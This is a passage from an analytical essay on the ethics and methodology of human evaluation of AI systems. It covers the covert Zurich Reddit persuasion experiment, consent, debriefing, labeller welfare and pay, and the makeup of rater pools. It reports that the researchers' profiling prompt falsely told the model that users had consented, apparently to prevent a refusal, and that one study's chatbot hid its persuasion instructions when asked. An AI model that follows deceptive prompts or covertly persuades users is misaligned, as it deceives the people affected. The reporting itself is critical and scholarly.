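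The researchers write in their draft that the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson gave a fuller account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The spokesperson said the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding, and the researchers told participants nothing and broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the committee had approved arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised replies without asking it.

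404 Media printed the profiling model's instructions, which falsely state that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Presumably someone included this claim because they expected the model to refuse without it.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on April 26, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. They would have declined if the researchers had asked first, according to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. But one moderator says in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the moderators gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand, and objects that this team manipulated members instead of observing them. The moderators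 also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone.

The researchers argued that people on this forum ask for opposing arguments, that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but would not try to suppress the results, because it considered the risks minimal and the insights important. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish.

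By then, the draft was already in circulation. It reports that 18% of the personalised replies, 17% of the generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model earned a delta, compared with 3% of human replies. The comparison is shaky because the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, which had since disappeared. If people tended to delete posts when the replies annoyed them, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's persuasiveness. The gap between 18% and 17% is also far too small to distinguish from chance, so profiling strangers, the most intrusive part of the experiment, brought no measurable gain in persuasion.

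### When may researchers conceal something?

Researchers can sometimes legitimately conceal what a study is testing. Suppose they want to know how well a chatbot can persuade people who don't suspect it is trying to. If they warn a participant that the chatbot will argue against her view on taxes, she will be on her guard, and they won't learn how unsuspecting people respond. Studies of whether users notice an AI system's mistakes have the same problem, because users who know to expect mistakes will look for them.

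In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains what she would check before allowing research without consent. The study should carry only everyday risks. No other method should be able to answer the question, and the answer should be worth the loss of consent. As soon as possible, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them remove their data. If the study takes place in a community, the community's authorities must agree first, as a school's administration would before researchers studied its pupils. The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent are similar but don't require a community's permission.

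The Zurich researchers had no such permission and offered users no way to opt out. Hurst also thinks impersonating a trauma therapist probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this as a committee member.

The researchers' claim that deception was necessary justifies only part of what they did. To measure covert persuasion by AI, they had to hide that an AI was writing, but they did not have to invent a rape survivor, since a model can argue without a made-up life story. They could also have asked the moderators privately without alerting the users. The moderators would have refused, but that would have been a refusal of consent rather than a flaw in the method.

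According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), psychologists permit deceiving participants if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth, while economists generally forbid it. Surveys of economists and of participants suggest that people mind an outright lie more than an omission.

A team can also limit deception to people who have agreed to take part in a study. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), participants consented to test an AI assistant for Reddit and believed they were seeing live posts. The researchers had generated the posts, comments and usernames with AI, and nothing participants typed reached the real site. The study was less realistic because nobody in the simulated threads replied to participants, but it avoided experimenting on Reddit users who had not consented.

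### Eight weeks of covert persuasion, with consent

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied almost the same question as the Zurich team, but with volunteers. They built a chatbot platform and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot used by 1,422 of them had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's position on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody, whenever it could do so naturally. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

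All participants consented at the start. The researchers had told them how long the study would take, what it paid, and that they might encounter persuasive information. The list of disclosures doesn't include the topic or the possibility that the persuasion would come from their everyday assistant. This is mostly deception by omission, although in simulated exchanges one of the platform's two models kept its instructions confidential when asked about them. The Yale and Columbia IRBs both found the study exempt. That was lenient if they relied on the exemption for brief and benign interventions, because people used the chatbot for about twelve weeks.

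The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The topic never came up for four in ten people in the covert group.

These results also bear on the Zurich team's defence. The open conversation worked very well even on people who had read a general warning about persuasion, so researchers can disclose that there is a study, and roughly what kind, while hiding the specific attempt. However, Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their participants knew they were in a study, which may have weakened the covert effect, and people who are paid to hold ten conversations a week are not quite ordinary users. A team can estimate and report these limitations.

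### Debriefing

A debriefing is an explanation after the study of what the researchers concealed and why. Velez and colleagues don't mention one in their ethics statement. Whether participants were debriefed may matter little for basic income, because the effect was so small. Their pilot study is a harder case. In July 2026, they randomly gave 4,423 participants one of two versions of the chatbot. Whenever social media came up, one version argued that it is good for mental health and the other gave a balanced account. The researchers instructed the first version not to volunteer any harms, but to stop arguing for social media if a user seemed distressed.

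Three weeks later, people who had used the one-sided version were still more favourable to social media, by 0.10 standard deviations. Eight weeks later, they were slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider it harmful. By the final survey, the overall effect had shrunk to almost nothing. But for about two months, some participants slightly misunderstood the science on a health question, which a short message could have corrected. Sending it during the main experiment would have revealed what the study was testing, but that was no longer a reason to withhold it after the last survey, in early October.

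Other teams have done more. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent statement warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and every participant the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), participants were told at the end that some of the AI feedback had been deceptive. That disclosure is honest but corrects less, because participants may not know which explanations to disregard.

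People who never knew about a study are much harder to debrief. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to Reddit users, and some of the accounts posed as a human fan of the site. The researchers did not ask for consent. They plan to debrief users with one public post when the study is published, arguing that private messages would be pointless because people are unlikely to remember the interaction. They are probably right that people will forget, and receiving an award does little harm. But most of these users will never see the post, so they cannot object to the use of their data.

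### Privacy

The Zurich team's profiling model used only public material, but the profiles it produced were not already public. Someone might mention a city in one comment and a tax bill in another without publishing a summary of her likely age, ethnicity and politics. Researchers who use public posts without asking can also upset the people who wrote them. A British team collected and anonymised posts from r/schizophrenia to study how people experience the diagnosis. According to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, members of the forum objected that nobody had asked for their consent and worried that readers could identify them, and the paper was retracted.

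With consent, researchers can hold far more data about participants. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a "handoff document" from their usual chatbot, with their preferences and instructions. The team could read conversations on a dashboard and also had each participant's voter record, which included age and often party. Its system sent an instant alert when an exchange looked unsafe, so that somebody could step in. This protected people in distress, but it required the researchers to see what they typed. Participants in such a study need to know who can read their conversations and how the researchers will store them.

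### Harm from disturbing material

A developer needs examples labelled by people to train a filter for toxic text. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label such text in 2021 and 2022. They read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax. Workers told TIME that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty, that their exposure was limited and that they had access to counselling. Workers said that counselling sessions were rare because they were under pressure to be productive.

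A similar dispute reached a US federal court in January 2025, when contractors sued the data-labelling company Scale AI over psychological harm from disturbing prompts and images. Scale replied that it warns people in advance, lets them opt out at any time and offers wellness programmes. Offering these safeguards doesn't necessarily mean workers can use them, since an opt-out is of little use to someone who would lose her pay or her place on the project by taking it.

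Little is known about how often such work causes lasting harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red-teamers and draws instead on studies of content moderators, who remove harmful posts from social media. The two jobs differ. Moderators often decide on a post within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. A red-teamer may see far fewer items but has to take on the role of a trafficker or terrorist, plan what that person would ask and then judge the answer. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that good testing draws on testers' own identities and experiences. A woman who has been stalked may be the best person to test whether a chatbot would help a stalker, but the test may also hurt her the most.

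A common safeguard for images is to blur them or remove the colour. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) review the earlier evidence in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* and find it mixed. In one study, professional moderators worked with unmodified images for two weeks and then with modified ones for another two. Their positive feelings rose with greyscale images and fell with blurred ones, which they found frustrating. Neither change affected their negative feelings. In an experiment with mock moderators, those who could adjust the blur with a slider felt better afterwards than those who saw unblurred images, but those with a fixed blur did not. Being able to control the blur may matter more than the blur itself. None of this helps red-teamers much when they work with text, because they have to read it to judge it.

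There is also some evidence on training and counselling. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs who had access to a resilience programme during paid working time. Their average secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, was 21.1 in the first months and 21.2 about a year later, on a scale from 10 to 50. Burnout got slightly worse. The stable stress score is encouraging, but the researchers work for TaskUs and had no comparison group, and only 131 people had reached the last measurement. The other 180 had higher stress at the start, at about 21.8 against 20.2. That difference could be chance, or the people who found the job hardest could have been more likely to leave.

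Counselling may help less than employers hope. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes moderators who avoided the available therapists, either because they feared traumatising the therapist or because they preferred to leave work at work. In one survey, moderators had lower distress if they talked to colleagues or had services available to them, but distress did not differ significantly between those who used the services and those who didn't. People in worse shape are more likely to seek help, which could hide a benefit from counselling. The findings suggest giving red-teamers colleagues to talk to, which a crowdworker alone at home doesn't have.

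A study with raters should at least name the kinds of disturbing content before people sign up, let them skip any item at full pay, and limit the number of disturbing items per session. The researchers should also report who skipped which items, because if people with experience of abuse skip the items about abuse, the ratings of how harmful those items are will come only from people without that experience.

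### Pay and working conditions

Crowdwork platforms differ in the minimum pay they require. In 2025, Prolific, which many academic researchers use, required at least $8 or £6 an hour and recommended $12 or £9. Mechanical Turk had no hourly minimum. Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors should pay workers at least the minimum wage in the data collector's country, so an American team hiring in Nairobi should pay at least the US minimum wage. The code covers only papers submitted to the conference, so it doesn't apply to a company that never submits one.

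Hourly rates can mislead because researchers usually pay per task. Suppose the chatbot company expects raters to spend two minutes on each of the 20 pairs and pays $8 for the 40 minutes, or $12 an hour. A careful rater who takes three minutes per pair earns only $8 an hour, while one who clicks through at a minute each earns $24, so the flat fee gives raters an incentive to be careless. The company could measure times in a small pilot and base the fee on the slower raters. Paying everyone $12 for the task instead of $8 would add $800 to the cost of the study.

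Contractors employ many of the people who rate commercial models. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google, had told raters of the Gemini chatbot to stop skipping prompts that required specialised knowledge. They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. In September 2025, the Guardian described raters who had 15 minutes per task, down from 30, and had to assess medical answers without medical training. Google replied that the ratings are one of many signals it uses to measure its systems and don't directly affect its models.

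The same month, WIRED reported that GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 of these workers amid a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of the workers saw the dismissals as retaliation. Google said that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment.

The contractor may be responsible for the workers, but the quality of the ratings is still the developer's problem. A rater without medical training who has 15 minutes to check an answer about chemotherapy can record little more than whether it sounds right. She also has a reason to ask another chatbot. Evaluations would be easier to trust if developers published the time limits and the rules on skipping tasks along with the scores.

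### Withdrawal after training

A participant in a persuasion study can withdraw her data, but that doesn't undo any effect the study had on her views. Withdrawal poses a different problem for raters, whose choices may already be part of a product.

Companies often use pairwise choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score. For each pair, training adjusts the model to reduce

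loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the other. Each choice shifts a great many of the model's parameters very slightly, and the next adjustment starts from wherever the last one ended. No parameter contains one rater's 20 choices, so there is nothing to cut out. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, which passes her influence on to a second model.

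The only certain remedy is to retrain both models without her choices. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that requires less retraining. The company divides its data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. If all of a rater's choices are in one part, the company has to retrain only the model trained on that part, using 380 choices instead of 400. But each model learns from less data and may perform worse as a result. The chatbot still needs retraining if it learned from the old scores.

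The 20 choices are 0.5% of the total, and a chatbot trained without them would probably be indistinguishable from the existing one. But a rater may withdraw because she doesn't want to help build the product at all, so keeping even a small contribution may harm her. The company should tell her before she starts that it cannot take her choices out of a finished model. It can promise to delete them from its records and leave them out of the next model if it keeps track of which ratings went into which model.

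## Who should the raters be, and whom do they represent?

The relevant population under MEASURE 2.2 depends on the claim being tested. "People prefer the new health chatbot" is a claim about everyone who might use one, so the raters should resemble the adult population of a named country. "Our patients prefer it" is about the users of one product, and the health service could draw a random sample from its own patient list. "Its answers about dementia do not demean people who have it" is about people with dementia, who may never use the chatbot. Doctors or pharmacists should judge "The doses it gives are correct", because even a perfectly representative sample of the public would lack the expertise.

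Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if end users have to agree with a model's decisions, as with a filter for toxic language, the raters should represent those users. The choice of raters matters less for a task like counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, because any careful person would get the same number. But raters who decide whether a sentence is sexist draw on their own beliefs and experiences, so two of them can disagree without either making a mistake. Training raters until they agree doesn't solve this. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that focused so hard on agreement between its raters that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same violence category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, although few viewers would have put it there.

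### Where raters come from

Researchers can only sample people they can reach. Statisticians call the list of these people the *sampling frame*, and even careful sampling can't include anyone who isn't on it.

Crowd platforms such as Prolific reach people with internet access, spare time and a reason to do small paid tasks. Researchers often narrow the pool further. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how AI-written explanations change which answers people find plausible, accepted only people in the United States who had English as their main language, at least an undergraduate degree, no literacy difficulties and an approval rate of 99% or more on the platform. These filters probably produced careful work, but they excluded most American adults, who don't have an undergraduate degree. Paid raters also often include few older people. Of the 61 raters in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral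 Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), only three were 65 or over, and 36 were British or American.

Universities can recruit students, and activists will often help with a subject they care about. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), 57 raters judged YouTube comments about celebrities' scandals: 30 students, 17 activists and 10 researchers. The team had looked for people interested in the subject. This leaves out people who are indifferent to it, who may be most of the audience.

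Companies often hire raters as contractors through labelling firms. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark for AI safety across cultures and languages, relied mainly on two outside providers. It had 12 raters for India, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Raters had to be fully bilingual in English and their target language, which rules out most speakers of Tamil or Hindi. The Indian English group consisted of two Muslims, a Hindu and a Catholic. This group was diverse but not representative, because about four in five Indians are Hindu and four people are too few to represent India's population.

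The cheapest raters are the researchers themselves. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), four members of the research team scored the empathy of GPT-4o's responses about medical diagnoses. They did not see the scores that AI models had given the same responses, a sensible precaution, but they presumably knew what the study was looking for and had not been chosen as patients. Content-safety specialists know a company's rules better than the public does, but users may object to things the rules allow.

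Chatbot Arena is a public website where unpaid volunteers put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, object that these voters are self-selected and anonymous. Anonymity makes the self-selection hard to correct, because researchers can't weight votes by age, for example, without knowing the voters' ages.

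### PRISM and DICES

Most research on whether the choice of raters changes the result starts from two datasets, published in 2023 and 2024. For one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific. Participants completed a survey about themselves and then had 8,011 conversations with chatbots, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial topic. Up to four of 21 models replied to each opening message, and participants scored every reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

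The ranking of the models changed with the sample. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. The sampling problem remains even though these models are now obsolete. Some of the differences were probably noise, because when Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores varied so much that the top ten models were hard to separate. The topic also mattered. One model did well in controversial conversations and poorly in open-ended ones, while another did the reverse. Although the sample was unusually broad, its participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and they all spoke English.

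*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers excluded 19 of these raters for poor work, leaving 104.

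In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings by group. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it isn't typical. Across all the conversations, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect when the analysis held everything else constant, but combinations of the two did. The researchers estimated that East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to see a problem. Age had a strong effect, but the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about its direction.

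### Larger and newer samples

Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compare 28 models, two at a time, in conversations on topics they chose. They recruited 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics, and collected at least 1,848 comparisons from each. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

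With samples this large, chance is a less likely explanation than it was for PRISM. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in preference could move one several places. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that evaluations need demographically varied samples.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov rather than a crowd platform. The samples were nationally representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between four replies, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious and secular advice. Preferences varied widely within every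 country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, the values in their replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. Even a representative panel would therefore have had little opportunity to express its differences if it had to choose between ordinary model replies.

Zhang and colleagues then collected 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 paid raters in the same countries. They call subsets of these raters "balanced" on age, gender and ethnicity. They are careful, as more researchers should be, to reserve "representative" for the YouGov samples, which also matched each country on education and region.

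*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), a direct successor to DICES, covers AI-generated images. Its 637 raters were recruited in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They scored how harmful they found 1,000 images together with the prompts that had produced them. The differences between groups were small. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters the figure was 0.57, and for the youngest and oldest generations it was 0.503, which is statistically significant but of no practical importance. The gaps narrowed further when raters estimated how harmful *other people* would find an image.

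### What reweighting can and cannot correct

Statisticians call the reweighting that turned the chatbot company's 58% into 48.5% *post-stratification*. Petrova and colleagues did it with census data. Suppose older people are 30% of a chatbot's users but only 5% of the raters, and 40% of the older raters call a particular answer harmful, compared with 20% of the others.

Raw estimate: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 20% = 21%

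Reweighted estimate: 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 20% = 26%

Each older rater now has a weight of six (0.30 ÷ 0.05), and each of the others has a weight of about three quarters. The reweighted figure is the better estimate for the users as a whole, but it may be very imprecise.

With 200 raters, only ten are older, and four of those ten called the answer harmful. If one of the ten had answered differently, the figure for older people would be 30% or 50%, and the reweighted estimate would be 23% or 29%. A different answer from one of the other 190 raters would move the reweighted estimate by less than half a point. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 15 points for the older group, so the true figure for older users could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The margin of error on the reweighted estimate is about ten points either way, compared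 with six for the raw estimate, which is more precise but measures the opinions of the raters rather than those of the users.

The company cannot learn what another 50 older people would have said by counting the answers of ten older raters six times each. If it instead recruited 60 older raters and 140 others, the margin of error on the overall figure would fall from ten points to six. To estimate the older group's figure to within ten points, it would need about 92 older raters. Even then, older people from a crowd platform may be more comfortable with computers than the older people who use the chatbot.

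Petrova and colleagues use a statistical model that partly solves the problem of small groups. It gives each AI system an overall skill score and adds an adjustment for each demographic group, which stays close to zero unless the group's ratings provide good evidence of a difference. This method, called *partial pooling*, makes estimates for small groups much more stable, but it does so by assuming that groups are fairly similar. With only ten older raters, the model would pull their 40% towards everyone else's 20%, even if older users really do differ from the rest.

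### Small group differences and large individual ones

Some studies have looked for demographic differences and found almost none. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), age, gender and political groups all ranked the models' persuasiveness nearly the same way. Agreement with the overall ranking declined with age, but the study had only 58 raters aged 70 or over, compared with 774 aged 18 to 30. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on marketing ideas, age groups between 25 and 64 gave similar results. The youngest and oldest raters showed larger shifts, but each of those groups supplied fewer than 200 ratings, and the researchers warn that the shifts may be noise.

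In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' demographic traits explain their disagreements about the same text. Across three datasets, no single trait accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation, and in one of the three, DICES, the maximum was 1.7%. Belonging to the same group changed how often two raters agreed by at most 3.1 percentage points. Nearly all the disagreement came from differences between individuals, including individuals of the same age, gender or ethnicity.

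This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a trait can explain very little of the variation and still matter for an average. In the example above, older users are twice as likely as others to call the answer harmful. Yet knowing whether a user is older explains only about 4% of the variation in the ratings:

(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2²) ÷ (0.26 × 0.74) ≈ 0.044

The numerator is the variance between the two groups, and the denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no rating that averages 26%. Averaging over a large group cancels out most individual differences but not the difference between groups. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they had language models predict the ratings. Raters' demographic information hardly improved predictions for individuals but clearly improved predictions of averages.

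Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. POPQUORN is a dataset in which a demographically varied group of raters judged, among other things, how offensive Reddit comments were. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports significant differences between demographic groups, above all between age groups. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found that no trait had a reliable effect of its own in POPQUORN or in a second dataset, which covered hate speech. The results probably differ because Maurer and colleagues accounted for some raters being generally stricter than others. The 262 raters in their POPQUORN sample gave about 50 ratings each. If a test treats these roughly 13,000 ratings as independent, a few strict older raters can easily make it look as though older people in general are stricter.

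They did find that some traits mattered for particular kinds of text. The older the raters were, the more their scores depended on whether a comment contained hateful words. A team that compares only the overall average scores of old and young raters could miss this, so it should compare their scores on each kind of item separately.

### Reporting results by group

A team that reports results by group should choose the groups before it sees the data, and give the number of raters and a margin of error for each. Otherwise, a reader can't tell a real difference from one that ten raters could produce by chance. A team that tests 40 groups that don't differ at all should also expect about two "significant" results at the usual 5% threshold. Rastogi and colleagues tested about 40 groupings to see whether members agreed more with each other than with outsiders. After they corrected for the number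 of tests, the result remained significant only for Black raters as a whole and Black raters in the two younger generations.

A group's average rating is also a poor guide to how any one member will rate. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, warns against predicting individual ratings from group identity. An older person added to a panel of five therefore contributes only their own opinion and doesn't represent older people as a group.

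### Whose judgement should count?

When groups of raters disagree, someone still has to decide whether the chatbot may give the answer. Of the 104 raters who judged the reply about the lynching tree, 61 (59%) called it unsafe, so a majority vote would block it. But Aroyo and colleagues had aimed for equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White raters, which makes small groups easier to study but doesn't match the US population. If we assume that population is about 60% White and 12% Black and weight the ratings to match, the share calling the reply unsafe drops to about 48%, and a majority vote would allow it. If only Black raters decided, the reply would clearly be blocked.

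The argument for following the majority of a representative sample is that it treats every user equally. This seems right for questions of taste, such as how formal a chatbot should be, but a good average can hide worse results for minorities. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 people, with each panel picking a model for everyone else. All-White panels picked models that suited the US population overall at least as well as those picked by representative panels, but suited non-White people less well. There may also be no majority to follow. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared alongside up to three others.

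A second view is that the people an output could harm should judge it, because they would suffer the harm and may recognise things that others miss. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and found that South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 biased images, around 6% of the 450 in the bias category, that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. But members of affected groups disagree among themselves. For example, 30% of Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that some members of a community have reclaimed, makes the same objection to sorting raters into insiders and outsiders.

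Companies often leave the decision to experts. In DICES, safety experts and the majority of ordinary raters disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The experts may have recognised dangers that the public overlooked, or applied company rules that the public doesn't share. But experts aren't always stricter. In the image study, raters with training in safety policy missed many biased images that the diverse raters considered harmful. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy raters, because Rastogi and colleagues had prioritised images that these raters had only narrowly passed.

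The remaining option is to publish every group's result without combining them. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about disagreements before aggregating them, which is good advice for researchers, who don't have to act on the ratings. A company does, so reporting the results separately only postpones its decision. It should at least choose its rule before it sees the ratings, since otherwise it can pick whichever rule lets it release the product. The rule can also differ by question. The health chatbot company could follow its patients on tone and pharmacists on doses, and block an answer about dementia if more than, say, a third of raters with dementia or their carers found it demeaning. It would need enough of those raters, because with only 23 people, as in the lynching example, a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

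## What should raters be asked to do?

If a company asks raters whether its chatbot is "safe", one will think of dangerous advice, another of privacy and a third of rude language. The company will average answers to three different questions. A study can have construct validity only if raters read the question the same way.

Even simple questions can be ambiguous to raters. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, repeat an example from earlier research, "Is there a dog in this image?" Raters may wonder whether the dog has to be a real animal, and whether half a dog or a wolf counts. The suggested remedy is to have some workers look for ambiguous images, then have the researchers label a few of these and add them to the instructions before the rating begins.

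The chatbot company could treat "Which answer is safer?" in the same way. After a few trial raters have asked what counts as safe, the instruction might read:

> Imagine that the person follows the answer without asking anyone else. Choose the answer that is less likely to lead to physical harm. Ignore tone, length and layout. If an answer leaves out a warning that would have changed what the person did, count that as a risk. If an answer only tells the person to see a doctor, count it as safe unless waiting would be dangerous.

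The last two sentences settle borderline cases, which affects which chatbot wins. A chatbot that sends everybody to a doctor would do very well under this instruction, so the company also needs a question about usefulness. But asking separate questions is not a complete solution. *Style Over Substance* (2025) proposes rating several qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict, and reports that this clearly improved ratings by AI models but made no significant difference to those by crowdworkers.

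### Six tasks for the same two answers

Suppose a patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. Answer A warns her in two sentences that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and tells her to ask a pharmacist. Answer B gives the same warning in a friendly page with headings and suggests paracetamol instead, but it gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 6 grams, when the usual maximum for adults is 4 grams.

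| Task | What a rater might record | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | A: 3, B: 4 | Whether both answers are good or both bad | The reasons, and whether one rater's 4 is another's 3 |
| Agreement with a criterion, such as "This answer is safe to follow" | A: yes, B: yes | How many answers meet a fixed standard | The difference between a near miss and a disaster |
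| Pairwise comparison | B | Small differences between answers that would get the same score | Whether either answer is good enough |
| Best-worst choice, with two more answers, C and D | Best: B, worst: D | Most of the order among four answers | How A compares with C, and whether B is any good |
| Marking of errors | B: wrong dose | What is wrong, and where | Tone and clarity, and errors the rater doesn't recognise |
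| Free comment | "B explains more, but is that dose right?" | Reasons and problems nobody expected | How many other raters would agree |

Raters don't always give the same item the same score. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again soon afterward. People are more consistent about very good and very bad items than about those in the middle, so a five-point scale works worst for answers of similar, moderate quality. Some studies have found that people are more consistent when they choose between two options. Best-worst choices are efficient because picking the best and worst of four answers settles five of the six possible pairs.

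To assess factual accuracy, Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single claims and having raters check each one. A rater who scores Answer B as a whole may let its pleasant style influence her judgement of the facts, but this is less likely if she has to decide whether "the maximum is 6 grams a day" is true. But nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used rating scales to judge whether answers were correct and complete. Checking single claims doesn't help raters judge qualities of the whole text, such as coherence.

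### The Fraunhofer comparisons

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues at Fraunhofer IIS, a German research institute, tested how much the choice of task matters. They had four language models explain why the institute conducts listening tests, using a short text from its intranet, and took one of the best and one of the worst answers from each model. Twenty people judged the eight answers on honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower criteria. Five people were assigned to each of four methods: a five-point scale, agreement with a criterion, pairwise comparison and best-worst choice. Everyone could also write comments and was interviewed afterwards, bringing the number of methods to six.

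GPT-4 came first and Mistral-7B last under every method. In the overall results that Popp and colleagues describe, the only change is that Llama-2-70B and Luminous Base swapped places under pairwise comparison, although they write that the rankings between first and last "varied considerably". With five people per method, chance could easily explain the swap. Each method also had different raters, so the effect of the task can't be separated from the effect of the people. The choice of texts may have mattered more. GPT-4 had the highest average because its worse text was still decent, but other models' best texts were better than GPT-4's.

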